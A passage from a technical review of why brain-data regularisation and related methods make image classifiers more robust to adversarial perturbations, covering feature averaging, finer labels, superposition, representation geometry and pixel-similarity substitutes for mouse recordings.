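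In the averaging network, the evidence for the correct class falls from 1 to 1 − 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, and the evidence for the wrong class rises from 0 to 0.5, so the two classes are tied. In the separate-feature network with cubic activation, the evidence is 0.99³ ≈ 0.97 for the correct class and 50 × 0.01³ = 0.00005 for the wrong class.

Min and Vidal prove that with K subclasses, the averaging network fails at an L2 radius of about 1/√K, or 0.1 for K = 100, while the separate-feature network withstands perturbations of nearly √2/2, or about 0.71. No classifier could do much better, because subclass centres are √2 apart and 0.71 is half that distance. Learning features separately therefore increases the tolerable perturbation by a factor of about √(K/2), which is about 7 with 100 subclasses but only about 2.2 with ten.

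To be robust, the network must give each subclass its own neuron and also suppress weak responses. With separate neurons but an ordinary ReLU and no threshold, the attacker could still add up 50 weak responses, and a change of length 0.14 would be enough for a tie. The cubic activation shrinks weak responses, and the robust network that Frei and colleagues constructed uses a threshold for the same purpose.

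### Why gradient descent averages

Min and Vidal trace the averaging to the start of training, when the weights are still very small. At that stage the neurons mostly change direction. A neuron with weights w that counts as evidence for the positive class turns towards

the sum of y_k · cos(μ_k, w)^(p−1) · μ_k

over the subclasses that activate it, where y_k is +1 or −1 depending on the class.

Suppose two subclasses of the positive class activate the neuron, with cosines of 0.6 and 0.3. With an ordinary ReLU, p is 1 and both pull equally hard, so the neuron moves towards a direction halfway between them. With p = 3, the pulls are 0.36 and 0.09. The closer subclass pulls four times as hard, and the neuron ends up pointing to it alone. (With p = 2, the pulls have the same ratio as the cosines, so the neuron's preference doesn't change.)

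Min and Vidal proved this tendency for early training on a simplified dataset and conjectured that it determines the final network. In a simulation with ten subclasses in 1,000 dimensions, the neurons learned the two class averages with p = 1 and all ten subclass centres with p = 3.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved the conjecture for ordinary ReLU networks in a slightly different setting, where only the first layer learns. After the first training step, each example activates all the neurons that count towards its class. From then on, the examples' losses stay nearly equal, so each subclass adds about the same amount to the weights of each of these neurons, which come to point along the class average. The network is then nearly perfect on clean images, but its accuracy falls almost to zero under perturbations of order 1/√K, in units where each centre has length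 1.

Unlike the theorems of Vardi and colleagues and Frei and colleagues, this result covers a finite number of training steps. But its proof also relies on demanding assumptions, including that the number of dimensions grows at least as fast as K¹⁰. If the unspecified constant were 1, ten subclasses would require ten billion dimensions.

Li, Pan and colleagues also found averaging under milder conditions when they simulated ten subclasses in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. It persisted when the centres were not quite perpendicular or had different lengths, and when the number of training examples increased from 1,000 to 50,000. However, it depended on a small learning rate and small initial weights.

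The choice of optimiser can also matter. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) proves that, on a dataset of Gaussian clusters, a two-layer ReLU network trained with gradient descent learns a simple linear rule with a smaller margin than necessary, while one trained with Adam learns a nonlinear rule closer to the best possible one. So training on clean images does not inevitably lead to averaging, and a network trained with Adam might benefit less from a signal that discourages it.

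### What finer labels can and cannot do

Li, Pan and colleagues separate the features by changing the labels, rather than the activation function as Min and Vidal do. They train a network to classify clean images by subclass, then add up the subclass probabilities within each class and compare the totals. They prove that gradient descent now makes each neuron point to a single subclass centre. The largest perturbation the network can tolerate no longer shrinks as K grows, and it is within a constant factor of the best possible. The softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities, suppresses weak responses, as the cubic activation does in Min and Vidal's network.

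However, the proof guarantees a constant radius of just 0.1 times a centre's length, which is larger than the averaging network's 1/√K only if there are more than 100 subclasses. The actual radius may be much larger.

Training with finer labels is the clearest theoretical case of a clean-data objective that produces robustness, because the images are the same and the additional labels contain no information about attacks. In the simulation, finer labels made the network slightly more robust than adversarial training did. Adversarial training also pushed the neurons towards individual subclasses, though less completely.

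Finer labels do not force a network to separate its features. Li, Pan and colleagues give a counterexample in which the neuron for each subclass responds to its own centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class. For an image at one centre, the correct neuron outputs 2, the other neurons of its class output 1, and those of the other class output 0. The network classifies every subclass correctly, with a training loss close to zero. But because each neuron still adds up evidence from its whole class, a change of length about 0.2 can make a subclass of the wrong class tie with the correct one when K = 100. With separate features, the change would need a length of 0.71.

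Gradient descent avoids this solution in the theorem's setting, so the robustness comes from the labels combined with the algorithm's implicit bias. With brain data too, a network can match a clean target very well and still be fragile, depending on how it was trained.

### Experiments with two labels and ten

To test the theory on photographs, Li, Pan and colleagues merged the first five classes of CIFAR-10 into one class and the other five into another. They trained one ResNet18 on the two merged labels and another on the original ten. To compare the two networks on the same task, they added up the second network's scores within each group of five classes and took the difference between the two sums. They did the same with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, merging the digits into odd and even.

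On both datasets, the network trained with ten labels was more accurate under PGD attacks as the perturbations grew, in both the L2 and L∞ norms. Li, Pan and colleagues show these results only as curves and don't state the size of the gain. They also didn't test any gradient-free attacks. Still, the comparison isolates the effect of the labels well, because the images and the architecture were the same.

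In a separate experiment, the team looked for averaging directly. They took a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its final layer with a small two-layer ReLU network, and trained only the new part. They represented each of the ten original classes by its average response in the last layer they kept, then measured the cosine between these averages and the new neurons' weights. When the classes were grouped under two labels, each neuron was about equally aligned with all five classes under its label, whereas with ten labels, each group of neurons was aligned mainly with one class.

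The experiment shows that coarse labels lead the final layers to mix features that are already separate. It doesn't show that coarse labels have the same effect on earlier layers, because those layers had been trained with all ten labels. An experiment with features from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, gave the same result and has the same limitation.

Min and Vidal's activation function also helped on real images. They trained a network with 500 hidden neurons to tell odd from even digits, and it became more robust to L∞ attacks as p increased. Its neurons did not learn individual digits, but they responded in more varied ways than those of an ordinary ReLU network. Robustness also increased when the network had to identify all ten digits, a task in which each digit has its own label. The activation function therefore seems to do something besides separating the subclasses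 in the theory. It also makes gradients very small wherever responses are weak, which could cause gradient masking, although Min and Vidal tried several types of attack on the ten-digit task.

These experiments explain why two labels are worse than ten, but brain data reduce fragility in networks that already have ten or more labels. The theory can explain that fragility only if these networks also average features within each class. Li, Pan and colleagues conjecture that networks combine many small, meaningful features, such as the parts of an object, into one feature that predicts the class well but is easy to attack.

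### Labels for parts, and labels with doubt in them

If networks are less robust because they mix the parts of an object, training them with labels for the parts should help. Sitawarin and colleagues tested this in 2022 with networks that divide an image into labelled parts, such as a head or a wheel, then pass the result to a very small classifier. Li, Pan and colleagues cite the resulting gains in adversarial robustness as support for their theory.

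However, part-based networks differ from ordinary ones in more than their labels. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) notes that these two-stage models use many additional parameters when they classify an image. Their classifier also sees only the map of parts, which limits the evidence it can use. Another part-based model, ROCK, includes a step through which an attacker can't compute gradients. According to *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, this may have made ROCK look more robust than it is. A fairer test would give an ordinary network the part labels as an extra training task and then remove the extra output before the attack, as Shao and colleagues did with their brain-guided networks.

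Human judgements can also add information without naming any parts. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 judgements of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image. If 30 of 50 people called a blurry image a cat and 20 called it a dog, its soft label would be 60% cat and 40% dog. The team trained eight convolutional architectures on these labels and compared them with the same architectures trained on ordinary labels.

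Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10 images the networks had not trained on, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on ImageNet pictures of related but different things, such as zebras for the class "horse". The networks also became much less confident when they were wrong. Peterson and colleagues report that other soft labels reproduced human uncertainty less well, and that networks trained on human labels were more resistant to adversarial attacks.

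This is another case of a clean signal that improves robustness, but it is weak evidence for feature separation. A soft label shows which classes an image resembles, but not which features make it a cat, and a network could reproduce people's uncertainty with a single mixed feature for each class. Soft labels are perhaps closer to the mouse similarity table, since both describe how images relate to one another. The gain could also come from less extreme outputs near the boundary between classes.

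### Too many features for the space available

Networks may also mix features because of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature also changes the apparent strength of others.

Suppose a layer holds 101 features in ten dimensions. Even if the directions are spread as evenly as possible, the typical cosine between two of them is about 0.3. An attacker who can change all the features can raise the reading of one target feature by shifting each of the other 100 by 0.01 in whichever direction helps. The combined change has length 0.1 and moves the reading by 100 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.3. A change of the same length to the target feature alone would move it by only 0.1. On ordinary images few features are active at once, so the interference stays small.

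Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small networks that passed their inputs through a narrow layer. They derived the most effective perturbation from the directions of the features, and PGD found perturbations very close to it, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the network represented the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

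They then put a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers. For each successful attack, they measured the effect on the classes not directly involved and compared it with the effect predicted from the interference between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer but only 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. Without a narrow layer, strong weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the network used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

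These correlations describe the form attacks take but not how large they have to be. Attacks still succeeded on the ten-dimensional networks, where the classes interfered only slightly, so interference between classes can't be the main reason ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are fragile. Features in earlier layers may interfere more. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but have not shown that it is necessary.

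Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. In small networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, they increased superposition by making each feature active less often, and vulnerability mostly rose with it. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and the non-robust networks had about twice as much interference between features as the robust ones. Some robust networks resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features also matters.

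Gorton and Lewis could not directly change superposition in a real network, a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. As a proxy, they used the error of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few active features at a time. The error was lower for adversarially trained networks, which suggests that they have less superposition. But these networks also rely more on coarse patterns, and activity that carries less detail may simply be easier to rebuild. PGD attacks raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as expected under the theory, but FGSM attacks barely changed it.

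*Beyond Interpretability* (2024) compares ordinary learned features, which often respond to several unrelated things, with sparser features that each respond to a single concept. It reports that the sparser features do better on robustness tasks. "Robustness" covers several kinds of task, so the result supports the general idea more than it supports a claim about small adversarial perturbations.

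Superposition and feature averaging both make a network fragile by letting many small changes add up, but they have different causes. Superposition happens because the network is short of room, while averaging happens even when it has plenty, because training on coarse labels doesn't reward keeping subclasses apart. Finer labels should therefore help if averaging is the problem, but they could do harm if room is the problem, because the network has to represent more things in the same space. When Stevinson and colleagues added classes and kept the narrow layer the same size, robust accuracy fell.

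The experiments with two and ten labels do not distinguish between the two accounts, because the layer before a ResNet18's output has 512 dimensions, far more than ten classes need. Repeating the experiment with progressively narrower layers would show the width at which finer labels stop helping.

### Could brain data keep features apart?

A brain recording could act as a very fine-grained label. In the study by Safarani and colleagues, two images with the same class label usually had different target responses, so training encouraged the network to represent them differently.

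The mouse similarity penalty could have a similar effect. In an averaging network, all the subclasses of a class activate the same neurons, so two images from different subclasses have a similarity close to 1. If the network's similarity for such a pair is 0.99 and the mouse's is 0, the penalty is about 7, compared with 0.24 in the earlier example. The penalty therefore strongly discourages the network from merging images that mouse visual cortex responds to differently.

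This account fits the experiments with later visual areas best. Those areas carry information about objects, much as finer labels do. They gave larger gains than V1 in the fMRI study, although data quality may explain part of the difference. The account would also explain why the gain from IT recordings did not extend to kinds of object missing from the recordings, since finer labels can separate only the features they distinguish.

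The mouse result is harder to explain this way. The penalty acted mostly on an early layer, where a network has not yet merged the members of a class. For the explanation to work, the penalty would also have to keep apart local patterns that occur both in the photographs the mice saw and in the images to be classified. The theorems about subclasses do not cover that case.

The evidence from the shuffled controls is also mixed. A shuffled similarity table still marks many pairs of images as different, so it could also discourage merging. This might explain why the shuffled mouse table kept part of the benefit. But shuffled monkey responses also differ from image to image, and they gave no benefit.

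None of the experiments with mouse, monkey or human recordings described so far measured feature averaging, and Li, Pan and colleagues did not test a network trained with brain data, so the link between the theory and neural-data regularisation is a conjecture. Their measurement would be easy to repeat on networks trained with real recordings, with shuffled recordings and with none, using CIFAR-10 with its ten classes merged into two. If brain data work by keeping features apart, neurons in the network trained with real recordings should align with individual original classes, even though the network is given only two labels. The recordings should also help less when the network is given all ten labels, because those labels also help keep features apart.

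## The view that robustness comes from the geometry of representations

A network that keeps subclasses apart arranges its responses to images differently from one that merges them. Some researchers attribute robustness to the arrangement itself. They think a network is robust when its responses to one kind of object lie close together and far from its responses to other kinds, whichever features produce that pattern.

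On this view, the low-frequency preference of brain-trained networks would be a by-product of better-arranged representations and need not cause the robustness. In 2026 Shao and colleagues suggested that a system trained to tell objects apart will emphasise whatever differs reliably between objects and stays the same when an object moves or turns. Coarse shape fits that description better than fine texture, so improving the arrangement could also shift the network towards low frequencies.

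### Object manifolds and untangling

Each view of a mug produces a pattern of activity in a brain area or a network layer. We can treat that pattern as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron or unit. Turning the mug, moving it or dimming the light changes the pattern and so moves the point. The points for all possible views form a continuous surface called the mug's object manifold.

In the space of raw pixels, the manifolds of different objects are tangled. Sliding a mug across the picture can change more pixels than replacing it with a bowl of the same colour. DiCarlo and Cox proposed in 2007 that the visual system gradually untangles these surfaces. Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020) explain in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* that manifolds are untangled when a linear hyperplane (a flat boundary) can separate them.

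Images of two pixels are enough to show the problem. A plain object makes both pixels equal, so it gives (0, 0) in the dark and (1, 1) in the light. A striped object gives (0, 1) or (1, 0), depending on which way round it is. The two views of each object sit at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates the plain object's views from the striped object's. But a unit that outputs the absolute difference between the pixels gives 0 for the plain object and 1 for the striped one, and a threshold of 0.5 separates them.

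Once manifolds are separable, their size and spacing determine how far a response can shift before it is misclassified. Suppose the responses to the mug and the bowl each lie within 1 unit of their own centre, and the centres are 4 units apart. With a boundary halfway between the centres, every response is at least 1 unit from the wrong side. If both radii shrink to 0.5, that minimum grows to 1.5.

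However, an attacker can change the response only by changing pixels. If a pixel change of length 1 can move the response by at most K units, a response m units from the boundary is safe from any perturbation shorter than m/K. With K = 10, a response 1.5 units from the boundary is safe from perturbations shorter than 0.15. Multiplying every response by ten would raise both m and K tenfold, so it would add no protection. Compact, well-separated manifolds therefore make a network robust only if the network doesn't produce them by magnifying small differences between images.

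### Category manifolds in the brain-guided networks

The main evidence comes from the fMRI study that ranked seven visual areas by the robustness they gave to networks. In the revised version, *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Shao, Ma and colleagues measured the manifolds of whole categories in the brain scans. These manifolds were smaller and easier to separate with a flat boundary in later visual areas. An abstract by Shao, Zhou and Beck for the Vision Sciences Society's *Theory* session (2025) adds that the manifolds had fewer dimensions in these areas. Networks trained on the scans inherited these properties, which predicted how much robustness they gained.

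This prediction is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anything that changes steadily along the visual pathway will correlate with robustness in these networks. For example, reliance on a middle band of spatial frequencies correlated with the gains at 0.98, yet training networks to rely on that band made them less robust. Data quality may explain part of the ranking, and it could also affect the measured geometry, because noise scatters responses around their centre and makes a manifold look larger.

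Shao and colleagues therefore tried to impose the geometry directly. Their new method, manifold guidance, aligns the network's category manifolds with the brain's but, unlike the earlier method, doesn't require responses to individual pictures to match. It improved robustness, and guidance from later brain areas again helped more. So a network can gain robustness from the brain without matching its detailed response to each picture.

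The abstract describes this match as qualitative, so it is unclear how much of the original gain comes from the coarse geometry. Manifold guidance may also convey more than compactness. For example, the arrangement of the categories may show that dogs are more like cats than like trucks, which ordinary labels do not show. People's soft labels convey similar information and also made networks more robust. Shao and colleagues attribute the brain's robustness only "in part" to more separable manifolds.

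Separability may not be what makes a representation brain-like. At the same Vision Sciences Society session, Conwell and Bonner reported comparing more than 1,200 networks on 21 measures of manifold geometry. The best predictor of a network's match with later visual cortex was a signal-to-noise ratio associated with learning new categories from a few examples. It did better than manifold capacity, which reflects how many objects a flat boundary can sort. Conwell and Bonner conclude that this part of the brain may supply features that other areas use for recognition. They did not try to predict robustness, but a network could evidently become more brain-like without its categories becoming much easier to separate.

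### Smoothness, shape and the weight-decay controls

In the first version of the fMRI study, Shao and colleagues looked for signs of better geometry in the networks' behaviour. They expected that if a network places an image and its slightly altered copies close together, its loss will change slowly around the image. For each clean image, they used PGD to search a small neighbourhood for a damaging perturbation, then measured the length of the loss gradient there. They converted this length, g, to a smoothness score of e^(−g), so a gradient of length 0.5 scores 0.61 and one of length 2 scores 0.14.

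All the brain-guided networks were smoother than the comparison networks at every neighbourhood size. Guidance from later areas generally produced smoother networks, although networks guided by V2 were slightly less smooth than those guided by V1.

Smoothness explains little about robustness because a smoother network is harder to attack almost by definition. To make the network misclassify an image, an attacker must push the correct class's probability down to one half or less, which means raising the loss to at least 0.69. If the loss on a clean image is 0.1 and the gradient's length never exceeds 0.5 nearby, no perturbation with an L2 norm below about 1.2 can raise the loss that far. This leaves open why brain data make the network smoother.

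The team also tested whether the networks classified by shape or by texture, using pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a llama with the texture of broccoli. When the networks chose one of the two objects, the comparison networks mostly went by texture. The brain-guided networks went by shape more often, especially those guided by later brain areas.

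To test whether any smooth network would behave this way, Shao and colleagues trained five more ResNet18s without brain data, varying the weight decay to match the brain-guided networks' approximate range of smoothness. Stronger weight decay made the networks smoother and more robust to PGD, but it increased their preference for shape much less than guidance from later areas did.

The controls show that brain guidance has an effect that weight decay does not, but they don't show that this difference causes the robustness. If anything, they suggest that a preference for shape isn't necessary, since the weight-decay networks became more robust without acquiring much of one.

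Attacks transferred from another network seem to provide better evidence. At similar levels of smoothness, the brain-guided networks resisted adversarial images built against an ordinary ResNet18 better than the weight-decay networks did. But attacks usually transfer best between similar networks, and the weight-decay networks represented images in much the same way as the ResNet18, while the brain-guided networks represented them differently. The brain-guided networks could therefore have done better more because they differed from the ResNet18 than because their geometry made them robust. Attacking both groups directly at matched smoothness would help settle this.

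### The 1/n spectrum

Another version of the geometric view concerns the whole set of responses rather than the separation between categories. It starts from a finding that Stringer and colleagues reported in 2019. They recorded about 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex while the animals saw large sets of images, including 2,800 from ImageNet, and found that the variance of the n-th pattern of activity fell roughly as 1/n. Kong and colleagues compared their networks with this spectrum.

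The exponent α in 1/n^α determines how activity is spread across dimensions. In a code with 1,000 dimensions, the first ten carry 94% of the variance when α = 2, 39% when α = 1 and 8% when α = 0.5. The code has little room for detail when α is large, but as α shrinks it gives more weight to detail that changes rapidly from one image to the next.

Stringer and colleagues proved that a code can be smooth only if the variance of its successive patterns falls fast enough. The simplest case is a code for a single angle, such as the orientation of a bar. Its patterns can be waves that repeat k times per turn. The slope of such a wave is proportional to k times its height, so if its variance is 1/k^α, its average squared slope is proportional to k²/k^α. For the code to be smooth, the sum of these terms over all k must be finite, which requires α to be greater than 3.

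Images vary in many more ways than an angle does. If they vary in d ways, the number of waves up to frequency k grows as k^d, so the n-th pattern has a frequency of about n^(1/d). The same calculation then gives the condition

α > 1 + 2/d.

The threshold is 3 for d = 1 and 1.02 for d = 100. A mouse code with α slightly above 1 is therefore almost as detailed as a smooth code can be. Stringer and colleagues conjectured that this code balances detail against robustness.

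The theorem assumes infinitely many neurons. In a real network the sum is always finite, so the threshold indicates a tendency rather than a sharp change. The theorem also concerns the average slope over all stimuli, but an attacker needs only one steep direction at one image.

### Imposing the spectrum on a network

Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, tested the conjecture by training networks to have this spectrum. They used the MNIST digits and no brain recordings. All that their penalty takes from the mouse is the shape of the curve:

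R = (β/N) · Σ [ (λ_n/γ_n − 1)² + max(0, λ_n/γ_n − 1) ].

Here λ_n is the variance of the n-th pattern in a layer of N units, γ_n is its target on a 1/n curve, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The sum starts at the tenth pattern because the mouse data follow the curve only from about there. The second term makes the penalty larger for too much variance than for too little, so a variance 50% above its target adds 0.75 to the sum, while one 50% below adds 0.25.

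The benefit depended on the network and on which layers had the penalty:

| Network | Layers with the penalty | Robustness to FGSM and PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | The hidden layer | Improved |
| Three fully connected layers | Last layer | No change |
| Three fully connected layers | All three | Improved |
| Two convolutional layers and one fully connected | Last layer | Improved |
| Two convolutional layers and one fully connected | All three | Improved by about the same amount |

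The second row is a problem for a theory that considers only a network's final representation. Nassar and colleagues explored this problem further by forcing the middle layer of the fully connected network to have a flat spectrum, with equal variance in every direction. This made the network easier to attack, and giving the last layer a 1/n tail didn't make it robust again. A layer can therefore have the right spectrum and still be fragile because of the layers before it.

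The experiment also doesn't fit the conjectured mechanism neatly. If an ordinary network were fragile because its spectrum fell too slowly, the penalty should have concentrated its activity in fewer dimensions. But with one hidden layer, the regularised network needed far more dimensions than the ordinary one to reach 90% of its variance. This figure doesn't capture the far end of the spectrum, which smoothness depends on. Still, the gain may have come from using more dimensions rather than from a smoother code. By contrast, adversarial training made the spectrum steeper in the ResNets that Kong and colleagues studied.

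Nassar and colleagues also compared their spectral penalty with Jacobian regularisation, which penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Jacobian regularisation gave more protection against attacks, even though the resulting networks did not have a 1/n spectrum. Under white noise the gap was smaller, and the spectral penalty did better in the convolutional networks. Nassar and colleagues conclude that a 1/n spectrum is sufficient but not necessary for robustness. Their evidence that it is sufficient is limited to small networks on an easy dataset, with three training runs each and no gradient-free attack.

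The spectrum can't explain why brain data must be paired with the right images. Shuffling the monkey recordings reassigned the responses to different pictures without changing their spectrum, yet it eliminated the benefit. The comparison is imperfect because a network can't learn random pairings well and may never have acquired the spectrum of its targets. Still, if the spectrum contributes anything, it probably contributes to the part of the mouse effect that remained after shuffling.

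### Geometry in the space of images

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the geometry of the images themselves. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence, including inputs that look like noise to a person. If this set extends in almost every direction, any image will probably be close to a member of it.

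They measure its size with the participation ratio, a count of dimensions that gives more weight to directions with more variance:

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Three directions with equal variance give d = 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network's perceptual manifolds had about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural photographs of a single class. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds were more robust, and images lay farther from their manifolds.

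A simplified model in which the manifold is an ellipsoid shows how dimension could matter. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from very low to 3,072, the average squared distance from a random image to it falls from about 500 to about 50, which is a fall in distance from about 22 to 7. But 7 is still four times the L2 length of the largest perturbation in the usual L∞ test. The model gets the direction of the effect right but doesn't explain why real attacks can be so small.

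The correlation across networks may also come partly from how the manifold is measured. To sample it, Salvatore and colleagues start from random noise and adjust the noise until the network's confidence passes 90%. For a fragile network, a slight adjustment is enough, so the samples are still nearly pure noise, which has as many dimensions as there are pixel values. A robust network requires larger changes to the noise, which can make the samples more alike. The number of dimensions may therefore be low because the network is robust.

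### Cause or redescription

The same difficulty affects the whole view to some degree. A geometric property that describes how responses change when an image changes slightly, such as smoothness, is close to a definition of robustness. For the geometry to count as a cause, we must be able to specify it from clean images alone, and robustness must follow from it.

Compact categories meet the first condition but don't guarantee the second. In Min and Vidal's model, the fragile averaging network sends every clean image at a subclass centre to one of two points, one for each class, which is as compact as categories can be. The robust network has a separate unit for each subclass, so with 50 subclasses per class, each class occupies 50 points, all √2 apart. The class averages are only 0.2 apart, compared with √2 in the averaging network. Yet the robust network tolerates perturbations about seven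 times as large. Compact categories on clean images are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness, at least in this simple case.

Manifold guidance is the most direct attempt described so far to change the geometry deliberately, but it takes its targets from the brain, so several properties change together. A cleaner experiment would use artificial targets that vary the radius of the categories while keeping the distances between their centres, the number of dimensions and the similarities among categories the same. The networks would need the same architecture, starting weights, training images and penalty strength, and after training they would have to have similar accuracy on clean images and rely on similar frequencies.

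The team should let the networks' smoothness vary, because compact categories could protect a network by making it less sensitive to small changes. They would measure both m, the distance from the boundary in the layer, and K, the most that a small change in the image can move the response. If smaller radii increased m without changing K, robustness should rise. If K grew in proportion to m, the network would be just as easy to fool despite its compact categories.

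## The view that brain data are not the active ingredient

Artificial targets would also help show whether the targets need to come from a brain at all. A penalty based on brain responses constrains the network's weights. It also gives the network information about which photographs look alike, which a computer could work out from the photographs themselves. Either effect might make a network more robust without anything specific to brains.

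If any constraint helps, meaningless targets should work about as well as real recordings. If the network only needs information about which photographs look alike, meaningless targets should fail, but targets computed from the photographs should work.

### Mouse cortex and pixel similarity

In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid re-examined the mouse recordings of Li and colleagues. They measured the similarity of each pair of photographs by treating each photograph as a list of pixel values, subtracting the mean and taking the cosine between the two lists. This pixel similarity correlated at 0.83 with the similarity in the predictive model of mouse V1, so it accounts for about 69% of the variance in the mouse similarities (0.83² ≈ 0.69). The two sets of similarities had the same broad structure, although the mouse values covered a wider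 range.

The correlation is plausible because V1 responds to simple local patterns of light and dark. Pixel similarity mostly reflects coarse layout, so the correlation is also consistent with the finding that the strongest components of the mouse table correspond to broad patches of light and dark.

Attias and colleagues first replaced the mouse similarities in the loss with the pixel similarities and left everything else unchanged. The network became somewhat more robust to Gaussian noise and to the boundary attack, but less so than with the mouse data. It became no more robust to FGSM images transferred from another network.

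One likely reason is that the raw pixel target is easy to match. A layer that passed the image on unchanged would already have almost exactly the right similarities. Training also determines which layer has to match the target, so an early layer that has barely changed can satisfy the penalty.

### A target with three values

The team then replaced the raw similarities with a cruder target, which depends on a threshold T:

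- 1 if the pixel similarity is above T
- −1 if it is below −T
- 0 otherwise.

In most experiments T was 0.8, and the penalty's weight α was 10. In practice the extreme targets fall just short of 1 and −1, where the arctanh in the loss is infinite.

This target forces an early layer to change. Suppose a layer still copies the pixels. A pair of photographs with a pixel similarity of 0.5 would incur no penalty under the raw target, but the new target is 0, so the penalty is 0.30. For a pair with a similarity of 0.85, the new target is close to 1. If that target is 0.99, the penalty is 1.9. The layer therefore has to represent moderately similar photographs at right angles and very similar ones almost identically.

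Attias and colleagues suggest that the layer learns to treat very similar photographs as small perturbations of one another. A noisy copy is also very similar to its original. If a photograph's pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a copy with a similarity of about 0.93, and changing every pixel by 8/255 gives about 0.99. If the layer treats these copies as it treats similar photographs, it will respond to them much as it does to the original, and little of the change will reach the rest of the network. Training on clean images could therefore protect against altered ones.

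The team reports that the first convolutional layer accounts for most of the effect. When the penalty used ImageNet or CIFAR-100 photographs, the first layer received an average weight of 0.62 and the fifth 0.38. But when it used CIFAR-10's own images, the first layer's weight was below 0.01, and the fifth and ninth layers received 0.56 and 0.38. The networks trained with CIFAR-10 images also became more robust, so the protection doesn't depend on merging similar images in the first layer.

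### How well the substitute works

In a ResNet18 trained on greyscale CIFAR-10, the three-valued target worked as well as the mouse data against Gaussian noise, transferred FGSM images and the boundary attack, averaged over seven training runs. The method also helped with colour images and with a ResNet34 trained on CIFAR-100. As few as 100 photographs in the penalty (4,950 pairs) were enough for a meaningful gain.

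The substitute's side effects also resemble those of the mouse data. Adversarial perturbations shifted towards low frequencies, and gains on corrupted images were largest for high-frequency noise. The team accepted settings that kept at least 90% of an ordinary network's clean accuracy, so clean accuracy could fall from 94% to about 85%.

Neither target protected against SimBA. This attack changes one pixel or one wave pattern at a time and keeps the change if the network becomes less confident in the correct class. The altered image is still very similar to the original, so a layer that ignored all small changes should have resisted the attack. This layer apparently ignores only some of them. If the team used the version that changes single pixels, the result also fits the 2019 mouse study's statement that the brain data gave no protection in the L0 norm, which counts changed values.

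The shared gains and the shared shift towards low frequencies are better evidence that the two targets work in the same way than their shared failure against SimBA. That failure is weak evidence because ordinary networks are also vulnerable to SimBA.

### What black-box attacks leave open

All the attacks in the pixel study were black-box attacks, in which the attacker can query the network but can't see its weights or gradients. Masked gradients can't make these attacks fail, but the attacks often miss small perturbations that an attack with access to the gradients would find.

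The main concern is the boundary attack, which Attias and colleagues ran for only 50 steps in most tests, but for 10,000 steps when they analysed the frequencies of the perturbations. Two networks that look equally robust after 50 steps could differ after more steps, as the attack gets closer to the smallest perturbation that fools each network.

The transferred FGSM images came from an ordinary network, so they might fail on a regularised one just because it represents images differently.

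Showing that pixels can fully replace the recordings would require running the gradient-based attacks from the mouse study on both kinds of network.

Even if the two targets performed equally well, they might do so for different reasons. Two more tables would help distinguish those reasons. The first would rank pairs of photographs by pixel similarity but use the mouse values, so that the pair with the most similar pixels received the highest mouse value, and so on down the ranking. If this table worked as well as the mouse table, the raw pixel target probably did worse because its values covered too narrow a range. The second would contain only the part of the mouse similarities that pixel similarity doesn't predict. If training on that remainder made networks more robust than training on a shuffled version of it, the mouse data must contribute something beyond pixels.

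### Why shuffled and random targets give different answers

The strongest objection to the deflationary view comes from the fMRI study, where targets without the right information gave no gain. In the mouse study, however, a shuffled target did help:

| Study | Target | What the target preserves | Gain over no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse V1, 2019 | Shuffled similarity table | The range of similarity values | Just over half of the mouse data's L∞ gain |
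| Mouse V1, 2019 | Similarities from VGG19 | Correct pairs of images | About a third of that gain |
| Pixel similarities | Raw values | Correct pairs of images | Some, but none against transferred FGSM |
| Pixel similarities | Three values | Which pairs are very similar | About the same as mouse data |
| Monkey V1, 2021 | Shuffled responses | The range of responses | None |
| Human fMRI, 2024 | Shuffled V1 or TO predictions | The range of responses | None |
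| Human fMRI, 2024 | Output of an untrained predictor | Correct images, random features | None |

The form of the penalty may explain much of the disagreement. In the fMRI study, an extra output layer had to reproduce the predicted brain response to each image, or to a wrong image in the shuffled controls. If the wrong image changes from step to step, as the description by Shao and colleagues suggests, the network can do no better than guess the average response. The extra layer can produce that constant by itself, so the penalty does little to change the rest of the network. This control rules out random disturbance during training as the cause of the gain, but a real constraint unrelated to brains could still help.

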